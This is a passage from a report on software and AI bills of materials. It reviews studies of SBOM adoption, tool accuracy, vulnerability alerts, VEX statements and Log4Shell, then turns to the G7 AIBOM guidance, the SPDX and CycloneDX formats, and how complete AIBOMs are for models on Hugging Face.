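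This left 620 SBOMs in 152 repositories. The share among popular projects may be lower than 0.56%, since the search for the additional 198 was biased towards projects with SBOMs. The share is similar in the main public repository for Java packages, where *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central* (2025) found SBOMs with 7,290 of 1,445,910 sampled releases, or about 0.5%.

These searches miss projects that generate SBOMs but don't publish them in the expected place. *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) found that projects rarely store the files alongside their source code, so it searched for commands that run SBOM tools automatically and found matches in 2,426 repositories. *Software Bill of Materials Adoption* (Nocera, Romano and colleagues, 2023) identified 186 repositories that used such tools, but only 46% of the projects it analysed had SBOM files available in the repository or its releases.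 A search for files could therefore miss about half of the projects that generate SBOMs, but doubling the figures above would still leave them near 1%.

*The SBOM Gap*, which Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues presented at the SANER software engineering conference in March 2026, examines which projects adopt SBOMs and covers more than 3,100 GitHub repositories. The researchers identified 261 projects with SBOMs, checked them, and compared them with a representative sample of projects without. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of having an SBOM vary with a project's traits, and repeated it on random resamples of the data to see which associations persisted.

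SBOM adoption was more strongly associated with a project's maturity and signs of organised collaboration than with the amount of development activity or the complexity of the code. Those signs included a structured system of branches (parallel lines of work on the code) and active forking, in which other people make their own copies to work on. One plausible explanation is that an established project with release procedures can add another automatic step with fairly little effort. The study shows a correlation, however, so organising a small project's branches wouldn't necessarily lead it to adopt SBOMs.

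Dividing 261 by 3,100 gives about 8%, roughly 15 times the share that Novikov and colleagues found. This would be the share of open-source projects with SBOMs only if the 3,100 were a random sample of those projects. A comparison of adopters and non-adopters needs enough of both, so the ratio may reflect how many of each the researchers included.

Gehrke (2026) presented a dataset of 468,550 SBOMs from open-source software. Such totals can also overstate adoption because one project can have many SBOMs, as with the 620 files in 152 repositories.

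GitHub's *Introducing self-service SBOMs* announced an export button that lets anyone who can read a repository generate an SBOM for it, without any action by the maintainers. A missing SBOM file therefore indicates that the maintainers have not published one, but users may still be able to generate it themselves.

### What producers and users wanted in 2023

*BOMs Away!*, a 2024 paper from the ICSE software engineering conference, records what practitioners wanted when SBOMs were newer. It draws on eight interviews and 150 valid survey responses, 84 of them from people familiar with SBOMs. The respondents included machine-learning developers, contributors to critical open-source projects, and people who already worked with SBOMs.

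Of 61 SBOM practitioners, 55 named managing dependencies as a main use, while 22 named licensing and 22 named security. Producers wanted SBOM generation to be automatic, and 28 of 34 thought a project should generate an SBOM with every build. When 41 producers, tool makers and standard makers were asked what an SBOM should contain, they most often chose the version number (24) and the licence (22). Users wanted better SBOMs, and a third of those in the main survey group complained of poor quality. Respondents also expected the developers of third-party components to write and distribute the SBOMs for those components.

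In ENISA's survey, 74% of respondents had partly or fully automated the generation of an SBOM for each release or build. CISA's minimum elements for an SBOM now include the licence. None of the machine-learning practitioners in the 2023 study knew of a bill-of-materials format for AI systems or datasets, but SPDX and CycloneDX now both have one.

Companies still get few SBOMs from their suppliers. Kloeg and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which at least 83% of organisations did not receive SBOMs with third-party software. In late 2025, 39% of ENISA's respondents never received them with the commercial software they bought, another 39% rarely did, and only 2% always did. The two surveys' questions differ, but there is little sign of progress.

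### Who pays, who asks and who reads

Developers of the most widely used components have the least reason to write SBOMs. Some, such as those of the Linux kernel, have few or no dependencies to track. An interviewee in *BOMs Away!* saw "a rush to add SBOMs to the middle folks" but no such rush among the original open-source projects. Companies further down the supply chain then have to document their dependencies themselves, so several may repeat the same work and each may miss something.

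Making the original developers legally responsible for SBOMs could reduce adoption. The study's one legal practitioner warned that a duty to certify SBOMs as complete or correct would make people afraid to create them. Practical help seems more promising. The Eclipse Foundation's *Driving Software Supply Chain Security* describes how its security team helps volunteer projects set up automatic SBOM generation, so that the foundation does part of the work.

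Kloeg and colleagues interviewed four business customers, three system integrators, four software vendors and five developers about these incentives, a sample too small to generalise from. Six of the seven vendors and integrators cited compliance as an incentive, and five cited their reputation. Two of the five developers cited ethical or ideological reasons. Nobody volunteered payment as a motive. Three of the four customers said they would pay more for a useful SBOM, although one wondered whether a product without an SBOM should be cheaper.

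The clearest benefit they described came from Log4Shell, a critical flaw that researchers found in the widely used Java library Log4j in 2021. One vendor thought an SBOM could easily have saved it 240 hours. A customer needed a month to sort everything out, partly because some suppliers didn't reply or didn't know whether they were affected. But a company has to update its SBOMs with every release, and they save this time only when a serious flaw appears.

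Only 10% of ENISA's respondents had mandatory SBOM requirements in their supplier contracts, and 37% included requirements case by case. About half needed a list of components at every level, twice the share that received one. The CRA will require a list of only the top-level components.

It is even less clear who reads the files. ENISA reported that most respondents didn't know whether or how their organisation used SBOMs, and that 67% saw a moderate or significant gap between generating and using them. The main users were security and development teams. Only 5% named procurement teams, who could refuse to buy a product with a bad SBOM. One customer told Kloeg and colleagues that knowing a supplier used SBOMs could matter more than what was in them. Two developers said that US agencies were already receiving low-quality SBOMs of little use, and six of the 16 interviewees feared that a legal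 mandate would lead to mere box-ticking.

A company has more incentive to produce SBOMs when it uses them itself. All three integrators and two of the four vendors thought SBOMs could help them find risks in the software they supply. The CRA similarly requires the manufacturer that compiles an SBOM to use it to handle vulnerabilities. This could work even if no customer or authority asks for the SBOM.

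It would work less well for open-weight models. The company selling customer-service software can scan its own product for torch, but it can't easily find a model's training data or base model that way. The company depends on the small team and the laboratory to record this information, and their work would mostly benefit companies that pay them nothing.

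## Are software bills of materials accurate, and do they help to fix vulnerabilities?

Two tools can produce different SBOMs for the same program, even when both work as designed, because they read different files. Suppose the customer-service product's project file lists as requirements requests 2.30 or later (a Python library for fetching web pages) and pytest, which the developers use only for testing. One developer also copies jQuery 3.4.1, a JavaScript library, into the folder that holds the product's web page.

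When the developers build the product, a package manager chooses an exact version of requests and downloads the four libraries that requests itself needs. Many package managers record these choices in a lock file. The finished product includes the copy of jQuery but not pytest.

| Component | Tool that reads the project file | Tool that reads the lock file | Tool that examines the finished product |
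|---|---|---|---|
| requests | "2.30 or later" | 2.32.3 | 2.32.3 |
| The four libraries requests needs | Missing | Listed, with versions | Listed, with versions |
| pytest | Listed | Listed | Missing |
| jQuery 3.4.1 | Missing | Missing | Listed, if the tool recognises it |

This version of jQuery has known vulnerabilities, and only the third tool has a chance of finding them. But examining finished files has its own problems. Compiled Java code, for example, names the libraries it uses but not their versions. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) compares how popular tools define a component and finds no settled view of what belongs in a bill of materials.

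In 2024, Yu, Song and colleagues found that four popular tools produced inconsistent SBOMs for the same projects. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, blame the input more than the tools. When they gave Syft and Trivy the lock files of projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP, the two tools produced identical lists of names and versions. The lists also matched the lock files perfectly, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the tools had made the lists from those same files, and both would have missed the copy of jQuery.

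Many projects don't have a lock file to read. Of the 2,414 that Zhou and colleagues collected, only 741 had one in their main folder. Among the rest, their scripts could generate one for 96% of the Rust projects but only 19% of the Python ones. A lock file generated today may also record newer dependency versions than those in a product that shipped last year.

### How much do tools agree?

In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six tools on 3,287 popular GitHub repositories in C/C++, Java and Python. For each pair of tools, they counted the matching packages and divided by the length of the longer list. Agreement averaged 7.8% for C/C++, 12.8% for Java and 10.1% for Python.

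These averages understate the agreement a company would see if it chose among the better tools. One of the six, ScanCode, found none of the packages in a separate test on 100 Python projects, and it lowers the average of every pair that includes it. The best pairs agreed on 64% of packages for Java, 46% for C/C++ and 33% for Python. Even so, a customer whose suppliers use different tools can't assume that a component missing from an SBOM is missing from the product.

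The researchers repeated the experiment a year later, in October 2025, with newer versions of the same tools. Agreement between tools had not improved. On average, only about half of the packages a tool listed matched those listed by its earlier version, although some tools were much more stable than others. A company that updates its SBOM tool may therefore see large changes in the list even if its product has not changed.

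The format can also change the list. GitHub's tool can give different lists for the same project in SPDX and CycloneDX because it uses different data services for each. Its agreement with Syft on C/C++ packages was 32% in SPDX and 9% in CycloneDX.

In the largest comparison so far, Gehrke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich collected SBOMs from GitHub, Syft and Trivy for 93,445 open-source repositories. According to the abstract of the October 2026 talk, the tools differ in which dependencies they list and differ significantly in how they record the links between dependencies. The abstract gives no percentages, so it supports the direction of Wang and colleagues' findings but not their size.

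### How often are the lists wrong?

Tools can agree and still be wrong, so researchers have also compared SBOMs with independent lists of what each project uses. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) studied the SBOMs that GitHub generates with one click, using 10,000 popular repositories, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. They also ran Syft, Trivy and Microsoft's SBOM tool on the same repositories. For 600 of them, they worked out the full set of dependencies using each language's own package tools or lock files.

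| Language | GitHub: listed components that were correct | GitHub: actual components it found | Microsoft: listed components that were correct | Microsoft: actual components it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 88% | 87% | 88% | 80% |
| Java | 47% | 38% | 79% | 98% |
| Python | 34% | 57% | 44% | 66% |

GitHub did well on JavaScript partly because the sample included only JavaScript projects with a lock file, which records the exact version of each library. Java and Python developers often don't specify exact versions. When a library's exact version is missing, GitHub lists the library but omits all of its direct and indirect dependencies.

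None of the 10,000 GitHub SBOMs met the US government's 2021 minimum requirements, because none named the suppliers of its components. A program can search for vulnerabilities without knowing the supplier, so this omission does less harm than the missing versions and components.

Wang and colleagues also found the tools unreliable for Python, using a different method. They compiled package lists for 100 projects from the project files and import statements, and two of the researchers checked every entry. In this test GitHub's tool did best, finding 58.5% of the packages, but it returned usable SBOMs for only 36 of the projects. About three-quarters of the packages had no exact version anywhere in the project, so a tool could only guess their versions.

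All of these tests involve SBOMs that researchers generated themselves. *JBomAudit* (Xiao, Kirat and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2025) examined 25,882 SBOMs that developers had published with their own software on Maven Central, the main public repository for Java packages. The study's tool searched each program's compiled code for references to outside libraries, identified the package that supplied each one, and compared the result with the first two levels of the SBOM.

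For a small package called env-var, the SBOM lists 3 direct dependencies and 17 indirect ones. The researchers' tool found 1 and 2 in the program file. Across the whole sample:

- 31% of the SBOMs omitted at least one direct dependency, and those that did omitted six on average;
- 90% omitted at least one indirect dependency;
- 75% listed at least one direct dependency that the code didn't use.

The first figure overstates how many libraries were missing altogether, because the researchers also counted a direct dependency as missing if the SBOM listed it only as an indirect one. Their tool also makes mistakes. On 30 projects that Java experts had checked by hand, about 8% of the omissions and about 21% of the wrongly listed entries it reported were false positives.

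The researchers' security test avoids the problem of misplaced entries. They loaded the SBOMs into Dependency-Track, a widely used program that checks components for vulnerabilities, then added the missing dependencies and ran it again. About 15% of the SBOMs had left out a dependency with a known vulnerability. One of them, for an Apache database driver, omitted the logging library logback. As a result, Dependency-Track missed a high-severity flaw in logback and 20 more in the libraries that logback depends on, six of them critical.

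Wrongly listed components caused fewer problems. Only 2% of SBOMs included one with a known vulnerability. Most of these entries were libraries that the customer's own system supplies when the program runs. They aren't in the program file, but a customer might still want to know about them.

Customers who used these Java SBOMs to rule out flaws, as CISA and its partners intend, could have been wrong about roughly one in seven of them. The CRA's narrower requirement, to list at least the top-level dependencies, would not solve the problem, since many SBOMs were incomplete even at that level.

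The errors have fairly ordinary causes. Two plug-ins produced 99.9% of the Java SBOMs that the researchers found, and each reads a single project file. More than three-quarters of the direct dependencies missing from the SBOMs were also missing from that file. In 1,236 cases, developers seem to have run the plug-in on only part of a project. These errors are often easy to correct once somebody points them out. The researchers contacted 13 projects, and six had fixed their SBOMs by the time the study appeared.

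### From a list of components to a list of alerts

A vulnerability scanner raises an alert for every match it finds, as in the earlier example of torch. The quality of the alerts depends heavily on whether the SBOM gives an exact version. Bhuiyan and colleagues searched a public database for setuptools, a Python packaging library, and found two vulnerabilities for version 77.0.3. The same search without a version number returned six, leaving the user to work out which ones applied. This is one reason not to judge an SBOM tool by the number of alerts its SBOMs produce. GitHub's SBOMs led to the most alerts in nearly every language, but some of those alerts came from entries without an exact version.

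An alert can be irrelevant even if the version is right. A product may use only three of the hundreds of functions in a library. If the flaw is in one of the others, an attacker usually can't trigger it through that product.

Zhou and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They scanned 16 projects, four in each of four languages, using SBOMs made from lock files. The two scanners together raised 113 alerts, but the researchers confirmed only nine after inspecting the code. The other 92% were false, mostly because the project never called the vulnerable function.

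Sixteen projects are too few to establish a general rate. The researchers also searched each project's code for the vulnerable functions, which may miss cases where one library calls a vulnerable function inside another. Still, the main finding is plausible, because a scanner that compares only version numbers does not check which functions a product uses. A developer who must dismiss 12 alerts for every useful one may well stop reading them.

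Software can do some of this checking. Zhou and colleagues could remove about 62% of the false alarms by analysing which functions each project called. But this analysis can run automatically only if the vulnerability record names the affected functions in a machine-readable form, and records in the main databases often don't.

Results also depend on the scanner. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven scanners on 48 software containers, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. One scanner reported 191 vulnerabilities and another 18,680. The two most similar, Trivy and Grype, shared 69% of their combined findings, and most other pairs shared far less. Similarity between scanners correlated closely with whether they used the same databases.

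### Do suppliers say which alerts matter?

A supplier knows its own code, so it can often judge better than its customers whether a flaw affects a product. It can publish the answer in a VEX statement, which identifies the product and the vulnerability and gives a status, such as "affected", "not affected" or "fixed". A customer's scanner can then hide the alerts that don't apply.

Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX is only a format for communicating whether a vulnerability affects a product. Somebody at the supplier still has to investigate each alert. This means more work for the supplier, but it can save a lot of work overall, since one supplier's investigation can replace those of a hundred customers.

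It is unclear how many suppliers issue VEX statements. Large companies such as Cisco do, but *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) found no real-world SBOM with VEX data embedded in the CycloneDX format, and few tools that could process such data. This suggests that customers will seldom find VEX data in the SBOM itself, though suppliers can also publish it separately.

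The open-source maintainers consulted for *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) were open to publishing VEX statements if a tool generated them automatically. Automation could defeat the purpose, though, because if a scanner generates the statement without anyone analysing the code, customers get the scanner's mistakes under the supplier's name. According to the same study, the CRA doesn't require VEX, so manufacturers will have to decide whether the work is worthwhile.

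Customers may not believe VEX statements. At an August 2024 meeting of US government practitioners (*S3C2 Summit 2024-08*, 2025), participants observed that the large companies leading the way in producing these statements benefit from declaring their products unaffected. One participant wanted audits, and several wanted a public record of statements that had turned out to be wrong. Until such checks exist, a cautious customer has to repeat at least some of the supplier's analysis.

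### The Log4j flaw of December 2021

People who argue for SBOMs usually cite Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the Java library Log4j. Programs use Log4j to record events, including text that users type. An attacker could send a program specially written text, and when Log4j recorded it, it would fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The flaw affected nearly every release from the first test versions of 2.0 to 2.14.1.

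Installing the new version of Log4j was often simple, but finding every old copy was difficult. Many companies didn't know they had Log4j, because it is often an indirect dependency and developers commonly pack it inside other program files. The first fix, version 2.15.0, was incomplete, so over the following weeks defenders had to check several times which version each of their systems ran.

A defender with complete SBOMs for every product could have searched them for the vulnerable part of the library, log4j-core, and listed the affected products and versions within minutes. After each new fix, the defender could have repeated the search with a different version number.

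The list would not have shown which servers ran the affected products, unless the company also kept an inventory of its systems. It also would not have shown whether an attacker's text could reach the log. One emergency measure was to delete the vulnerable part from the Log4j file without changing its version, so a product already protected this way would still have looked vulnerable on the list.

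The SBOMs would also have had to be accurate. Xiao and colleagues found that an adapter connecting other logging code to Log4j was among the 15 dependencies most often missing from Java SBOMs. These SBOMs date from 2023 and 2024, when Java developers had good reason to track Log4j.

Most organisations had to scan their systems and write to their suppliers. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined the episode in 2022, reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. According to the panel, the organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j. An SBOM could have saved the department some of that time, but staff would still have had to test and install the updates. The vendor who told Kloeg and colleagues that an SBOM could have saved 240 hours made that estimate afterwards, and other companies could have saved much more or nothing.

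### Do SBOMs shorten the time to a fix?

The accuracy studies don't measure whether SBOMs help companies fix vulnerabilities sooner, and it is hard to find any study that does. The case for a security benefit rests mainly on practitioners' accounts, such as those about Log4Shell, and on the reasonable assumption that people fix problems faster if they know where to look.

Novikov and colleagues come closest to providing evidence on whether SBOMs help to fix vulnerabilities. In open-source projects that publish SBOMs, they found severe flaws in dependencies that had gone unpatched for several months. An SBOM therefore doesn't guarantee a prompt fix. But with no comparison group of similar projects that lack SBOMs, the study can't show whether these projects would have been slower to patch without one.

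A simple comparison of projects with and without SBOMs would be misleading because, as Rabbi and colleagues found, adopters tend to be more mature and better organised. Such projects probably fix flaws faster even without SBOMs. A better study would follow the same companies before and after they adopt SBOMs, or give SBOMs to only some teams in a company, and record the time from the publication of each flaw to the installation of the fix.

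The authorities could use manufacturers' reports on exploited vulnerabilities under the CRA to estimate how long fixes take before and after the SBOM requirement starts in December 2027. However, they would struggle to isolate the effect of SBOMs because most of the CRA's other security requirements start on the same day.

Supporters of requiring a similar record for AI models can cite a plausible mechanism and a few cases in which a list of components would have saved time. But governments have promoted SBOMs since 2021, and there is still no measured improvement in security to cite. That is a reason to start with requirements that cost little, and to collect data on whether they lead anyone to fix problems sooner.

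### When an SBOM is useful

SBOMs have worked best when a program generates them from a record of exact versions. The lists in Zhou and colleagues' study matched because a package manager had already fixed the versions, and GitHub's SBOMs were most accurate for JavaScript projects with lock files. A developer who fills in the list by hand, or runs a tool on an incomplete project file, is likely to leave things out. Regenerating the SBOM with each release also helps, as does checking it against the finished product for anything that someone copied in.

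Each entry also needs an exact version and a stable identifier that vulnerability databases use. In Bhuiyan and colleagues' study, Microsoft's and GitHub's tools gave such an identifier for nearly every component, while Trivy gave one for only 18% of the components it listed in C projects. A scanner that searches by identifier will skip components without one and raise no alert, so the user may assume that those components have no known vulnerabilities.

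Finally, a program has to keep reading the SBOM after the product ships, because researchers will find new flaws in components that looked safe at release. Rabbi and colleagues audited 287 SBOMs from open-source projects and found that many were not ready for security analysis. In December 2021, a customer who had loaded their SBOMs into a program like Dependency-Track could have searched them all at once, instead of opening email attachments one by one. They would still have needed someone with the time and authority to install the updates.

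## What does an AI bill of materials contain, and how much of it gets filled in?

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is an SBOM that also lists models and datasets. The customer-service company would list torch as before, then add the model it downloaded, the laboratory's base model and whatever it knows about the training data.

*Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, is the closest thing to an official list of what these entries should contain. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies wrote it with the European Commission and published it on 12 May 2026.

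### What the G7 guidance covers

The guidance builds on an earlier paper by the same group, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which outlined "clusters" of useful information. Experts worked on the details from August 2025 to February 2026, adding some clusters and removing others. They settled on 50 elements in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What an author records |
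|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the AIBOM, when, with which tool and in which format; a signature; how components depend on one another |
| System-level properties | 9 | The AI system's name, producer, version and components; how data moves through it; its intended field of use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, producer, hash and licence; its architecture and training methods; its capabilities, limitations and lineage |
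| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's name, identifier, hash and licence; its content, origin, sensitivity and statistics |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system; a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures and certifications; how to contact the producer about security; a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security measurements, such as resistance to manipulation; operating figures, such as uptime |

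These elements are in addition to the ordinary SBOM ones. They include the weights file as an example of what to hash, so the hash element clearly covers weights. CISA's general guidance left that in doubt.

The two documents differ on who counts as the producer of a fine-tuned model, although CISA helped write both. CISA and its partners want one producer named for each component, whereas the G7 element can list every company involved in pre-training, post-training or fine-tuning.

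Lineage has no element of its own. An author can mention the base model in the description, which also covers the model's capabilities and limitations, or use the dependency element to record that one component largely derives from another. A program could search the dependency records much more reliably than the descriptions.

The guidance is voluntary. The working group acknowledges that an AIBOM alone does not make the supply chain more secure, because someone has to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools.

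The group also considered an element for a system's autonomy, meaning how much it can decide by itself. This element would help a customer judge how much damage an attacker could do by taking over the system, particularly if the system is an agent. The group agreed that autonomy matters for cybersecurity but left the element out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy differently, for example through safety requirements.

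CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’* quotes three specialists who welcomed the guidance but had reservations. Dmitry Raidman of Cybeats thought it covered 80 to 90% of what is needed, but not enough of what happens while a system is running. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber was concerned about how easily organisations could implement it. Raidman and Bardenstein have both built AIBOM generators, so they know the practical problems but may also benefit if AIBOMs are widely adopted.

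Allan Friedman, who led much of the US government's work on SBOMs, objected to the guidance's title, arguing that elements nobody has to include are not minimum elements. Because the elements are optional, two suppliers could both follow the guidance and produce AIBOMs with very little in common.

### How SPDX and CycloneDX record a model

The G7 document leaves the file format to others. SPDX and CycloneDX handle models and datasets in different ways.

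SPDX 3.0 groups its fields into profiles, which a bill of materials can combine. The AI profile's fields include a model's type, settings, training, test metrics, limitations and energy use. The Dataset profile covers where the data came from, how it was collected and cleaned, and whether it contains known biases or sensitive personal information. Other profiles cover licences and ordinary software details.

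CycloneDX treats a model as another component, with the type "machine-learning-model" instead of "library". The entry has the usual name, version, identifier and licence, and can also hold a structured model card. CycloneDX, SPDX and the G7 list often use different names for the same information. For example, a model's limitations go under "limitation" in SPDX, "technicalLimitations" in CycloneDX and "model description" in the G7 list.

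*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) is an account of how SPDX was extended, written by several of the people who did it. Their working group formed in 2021 and met online for an hour a week. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, only 20 of whom had attended more than six. The group considered 103 candidate fields and kept only those that were relevant, that somebody knew how to represent and that members agreed were necessary. The final AI profile has 20 fields, 5 of them required, and the Dataset profile has 18, 6 of them required.

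The group cut so many fields because practitioners objected to early drafts. Most organisations did not keep such detailed records, and a complete AIBOM for a self-driving car could have taken up several gigabytes. The group created one field for biases already documented, instead of listing every possible form of bias. Outsiders also suggested improvements. For example, after someone at a 2023 conference asked whether a program could search the energy-use figures, the group replaced free text with structured values. SPDX 3.0 came out on 16 April 2024, after nearly a year of public review.

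Rajbahadur and colleagues also checked whether the format can record the information people need. It could cover 13 of the 14 items they identified in the EU AI Act's rules on registering high-risk AI systems, and all 46 requirements they took from eight earlier studies. However, the format's designers did most of this checking, and it doesn't show whether anyone has the information to fill in.

In a 2024 trial, a team at a multinational software company tried to fill in AI bills of materials for other developers' models automatically, using web scraping and services such as Hugging Face's. The team could fill in 40% of the fields. Anyone who wanted the rest would have had to find it by hand or ask the developer.

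The SPDX group was preparing version 3.1 in February 2026, with new fields for agents, prompts and the history of a model's fine-tuning.

### An AIBOM entry for a fine-tuned model

Suppose the small team writes an AIBOM for its customer-service model, a fine-tune of the laboratory's base model with 1.7 billion parameters. The reader can't trust every field equally, so it helps to divide the fields into three classes:

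- **Checkable from the files.** Anyone can test the entry by downloading the model, along with any public model or dataset that the entry names.
- **Checkable only with the developer's help.** Testing the entry requires something that the developer holds, such as private data or training logs.
- **Bare claim.** Neither the files nor anything the developer could reasonably hand over would settle whether the entry is true and complete.

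All the values below are invented.

| Field | Entry | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | pkg:huggingface/example-team/shop-helper@3f9c…e1 | Files | Anyone can look up this exact revision |
| Hash of the weights | 8b1d…07ea | Files | Anyone can recompute it |
| Architecture and size | Transformer, 1.7 billion parameters | Files | The configuration and weights show both |
| Licence | Apache-2.0 | Files | The release includes the licence text |
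| Base model | pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base@a41f…9c | Files | The base is public, so an expert can compare the weights |
| Training method | Fine-tuning of all weights, one pass over the data | Developer's help | Requires the training code and logs |
| Dataset | shop-chats, 100 million tokens, private | Developer's help | Requires access to the data |
| Hash of the dataset | 52c0…b31f | Developer's help | Only someone with the data can recompute it |
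| Personal data | Names and addresses removed | Developer's help | Requires an inspection of the data |
| Test result | 91% correct on 400 private questions | Developer's help | Requires the questions and marking rules |
| Other training data | None | Bare claim | The team can't readily prove that it used nothing else |
| Intended use | Answering shoppers' questions | Bare claim | It only states what the team had in mind |
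| Known limitations | May quote old prices | Bare claim | A user can reproduce this fault but can't tell whether the team knew of others |

A field's class depends partly on what the developer publishes. If the team released its test questions and marking rules, anyone could rerun the test, so the result would become checkable from the files. Anyone could also recompute the hash of a released dataset, but a match would show only that this is the dataset the team named, not that the team trained the model on it.

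Some entries can also be checked only in part. The licence file shows which terms the team offers, but not whether the team had the right to offer them. Comparing weights can give strong evidence that a model descends from a particular base, but this becomes harder after heavy retraining or merging.

A signature shows who signed the AIBOM and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't move an entry into a different class, because the signer may still be wrong or dishonest. Even so, a signed bare claim has some value, because if it turns out to be false, the customer can prove who made it.

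When a researcher finds a flaw in the base model, the company mainly needs the identifier, the hash and the name of the base. In this example, these are also the easiest parts of the AIBOM to verify, because the company can check them without contacting the team.

### How complete are AIBOMs for models on Hugging Face?

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, by Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (July 2026), is the largest study of how much of an AIBOM anyone can fill in from public information. They collected the records of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. About 84% of these generate text.

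For each model, the researchers ran a generator from OWASP's project on generative AI security. The generator reads the model's card, configuration and other public details, then writes a CycloneDX file. The researchers did not fill in missing information by hand.

The generator also gives each AIBOM a completeness score out of 100, which has five categories:

category score = weight × (fields present ÷ fields in the category)

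It adds up the five scores and then applies penalties for missing fields. A model loses 10% of its total if two or three critical fields are missing, and 20% if four or more are. It loses 5% if five or more fields in a separate "important" group are missing.

| Category | Weight | Average share present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as the format and its version | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as the supplier and main purpose | 20 | 40% |
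| Basic component information, such as the name and licence | 20 | 82% |
| Model card, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 20% |
| External references, such as links to code and papers | 10 | 68% |

These averages come to about 57 points before penalties and 54.3 after. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, with the middle half between 50.9 and 58.1. Before penalties, nearly every model received the same 28 points for required fields and metadata, which partly explains why the scores are close together.

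The results for individual fields are more useful:

| Field | Share of AIBOMs that include it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to a code repository | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a research paper | 14% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.2% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
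| Intended use, ethical considerations, training information, test metrics | 0% |

Seven other fields were also empty in every AIBOM, including the system's autonomy and the standards it complies with.

Models that were well documented in one area were often well documented in others. Publishers listed technical limitations for 49% of models that had both a research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% of models that had neither. Among the models with both, however, publishers listed limitations for 84% of those without a licence and 37% of those with one. A missing licence therefore doesn't show that a publisher neglected the rest of the documentation.

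The 269 models with the highest score were mostly from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and many were quantised copies. Someone who republishes a well-known model in compressed form can therefore score as high as any developer in the study.

### What the completeness score can and can't show

The models' repositories probably contain some of the information that the study found in none of the AIBOMs. Intended use is a standard topic for a model card, and it would be surprising if none of nearly 98,000 fairly popular models had a card that mentioned it. Hugging Face repositories can also contain evaluation results, yet the AIBOMs contained no test metrics.

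The generator probably misses some of this information. Erfan and colleagues warn that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear. Several field names in their results, such as "informationAboutTraining" and "modelExplainability", match SPDX fields, although the generator writes CycloneDX files. It may check for these fields without a reliable way to fill them.

The figures for licences and datasets are more credible, because publishers enter these in the card's structured fields. The generator found no licence for more than a quarter of the models, and about 60% listed no dataset. The study left out the 97% of models with 100 downloads or fewer, which probably have poorer documentation, so the gaps across the whole site may well be larger.

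Scores can also be too high. Almost every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The generator checks whether a field is present, not whether its contents are informative or true. Publishers could therefore reach a required minimum score by adding vague statements that nobody can check.

The score is also a poor guide to whether an AIBOM would help with a newly discovered flaw. The model-card category has the most weight, but most of its fields are bare claims or need the developer's help to check. The fields counted in the study include neither the hash of the weights nor the base model. The customer-service company could therefore choose a model with an excellent score and still not know whether a flaw in the laboratory's model affects the model it downloaded.

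The study measures what a program can extract from public pages, which is less than what developers know. A developer can record its datasets, settings and hashes while it trains a model, and AIBoMGen, a tool mentioned in the study, does this and signs the result. The low scores are good evidence that outsiders can't produce a full AIBOM from today's model cards, but much weaker evidence about what developers could provide if required to.

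### Why few suppliers offer AIBOMs and few customers ask for them

In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published an analysis of this problem called *Driving AI Transparency*. In it, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that governments broadly want more transparency about AI supply chains, and SPDX and CycloneDX can store the data, but there is no consensus on which facts every supplier should provide. They call this gap between policy and technology the "specification layer".

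Without that agreement, suppliers may do nothing or spend money collecting data that does little to reduce risk, and toolmakers don't know what to build. Customers struggle to ask for anything specific, and few contracts or regulations push them to try. If each customer drew up its own list, a supplier would have to present the same facts in several ways.

In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7 guidance doesn't solve this. They consider some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. They also criticise the G7 for compiling the list without input from a wide range of the people who would use it.

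They suggest 21 fields, 12 for datasets and 9 for models, as a starting point for discussion. The list includes each model's lineage, which they call critical for tracing newly identified risks. It leaves out intended uses and security controls until people agree on common terms for them.

Some of the 21 fields would still be hard to fill in. Modern datasets often combine material from many countries, so a dataset may have no single country of origin. Many of the largest AI developers treat their training data as a trade secret. The memo would keep such fields and have suppliers state explicitly what they don't know or won't disclose, as CISA and its partners recommend for ordinary SBOMs.

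Friedman and Leiserson propose working on the supply of AI bills of materials and the demand for them together. An independent non-profit would bring together developers, customers, security specialists and governments to agree on the minimum elements. Under the memo's model legislation, an official would have 540 days to finalise the list and another 180 to add it to procurement rules, about two years in total.

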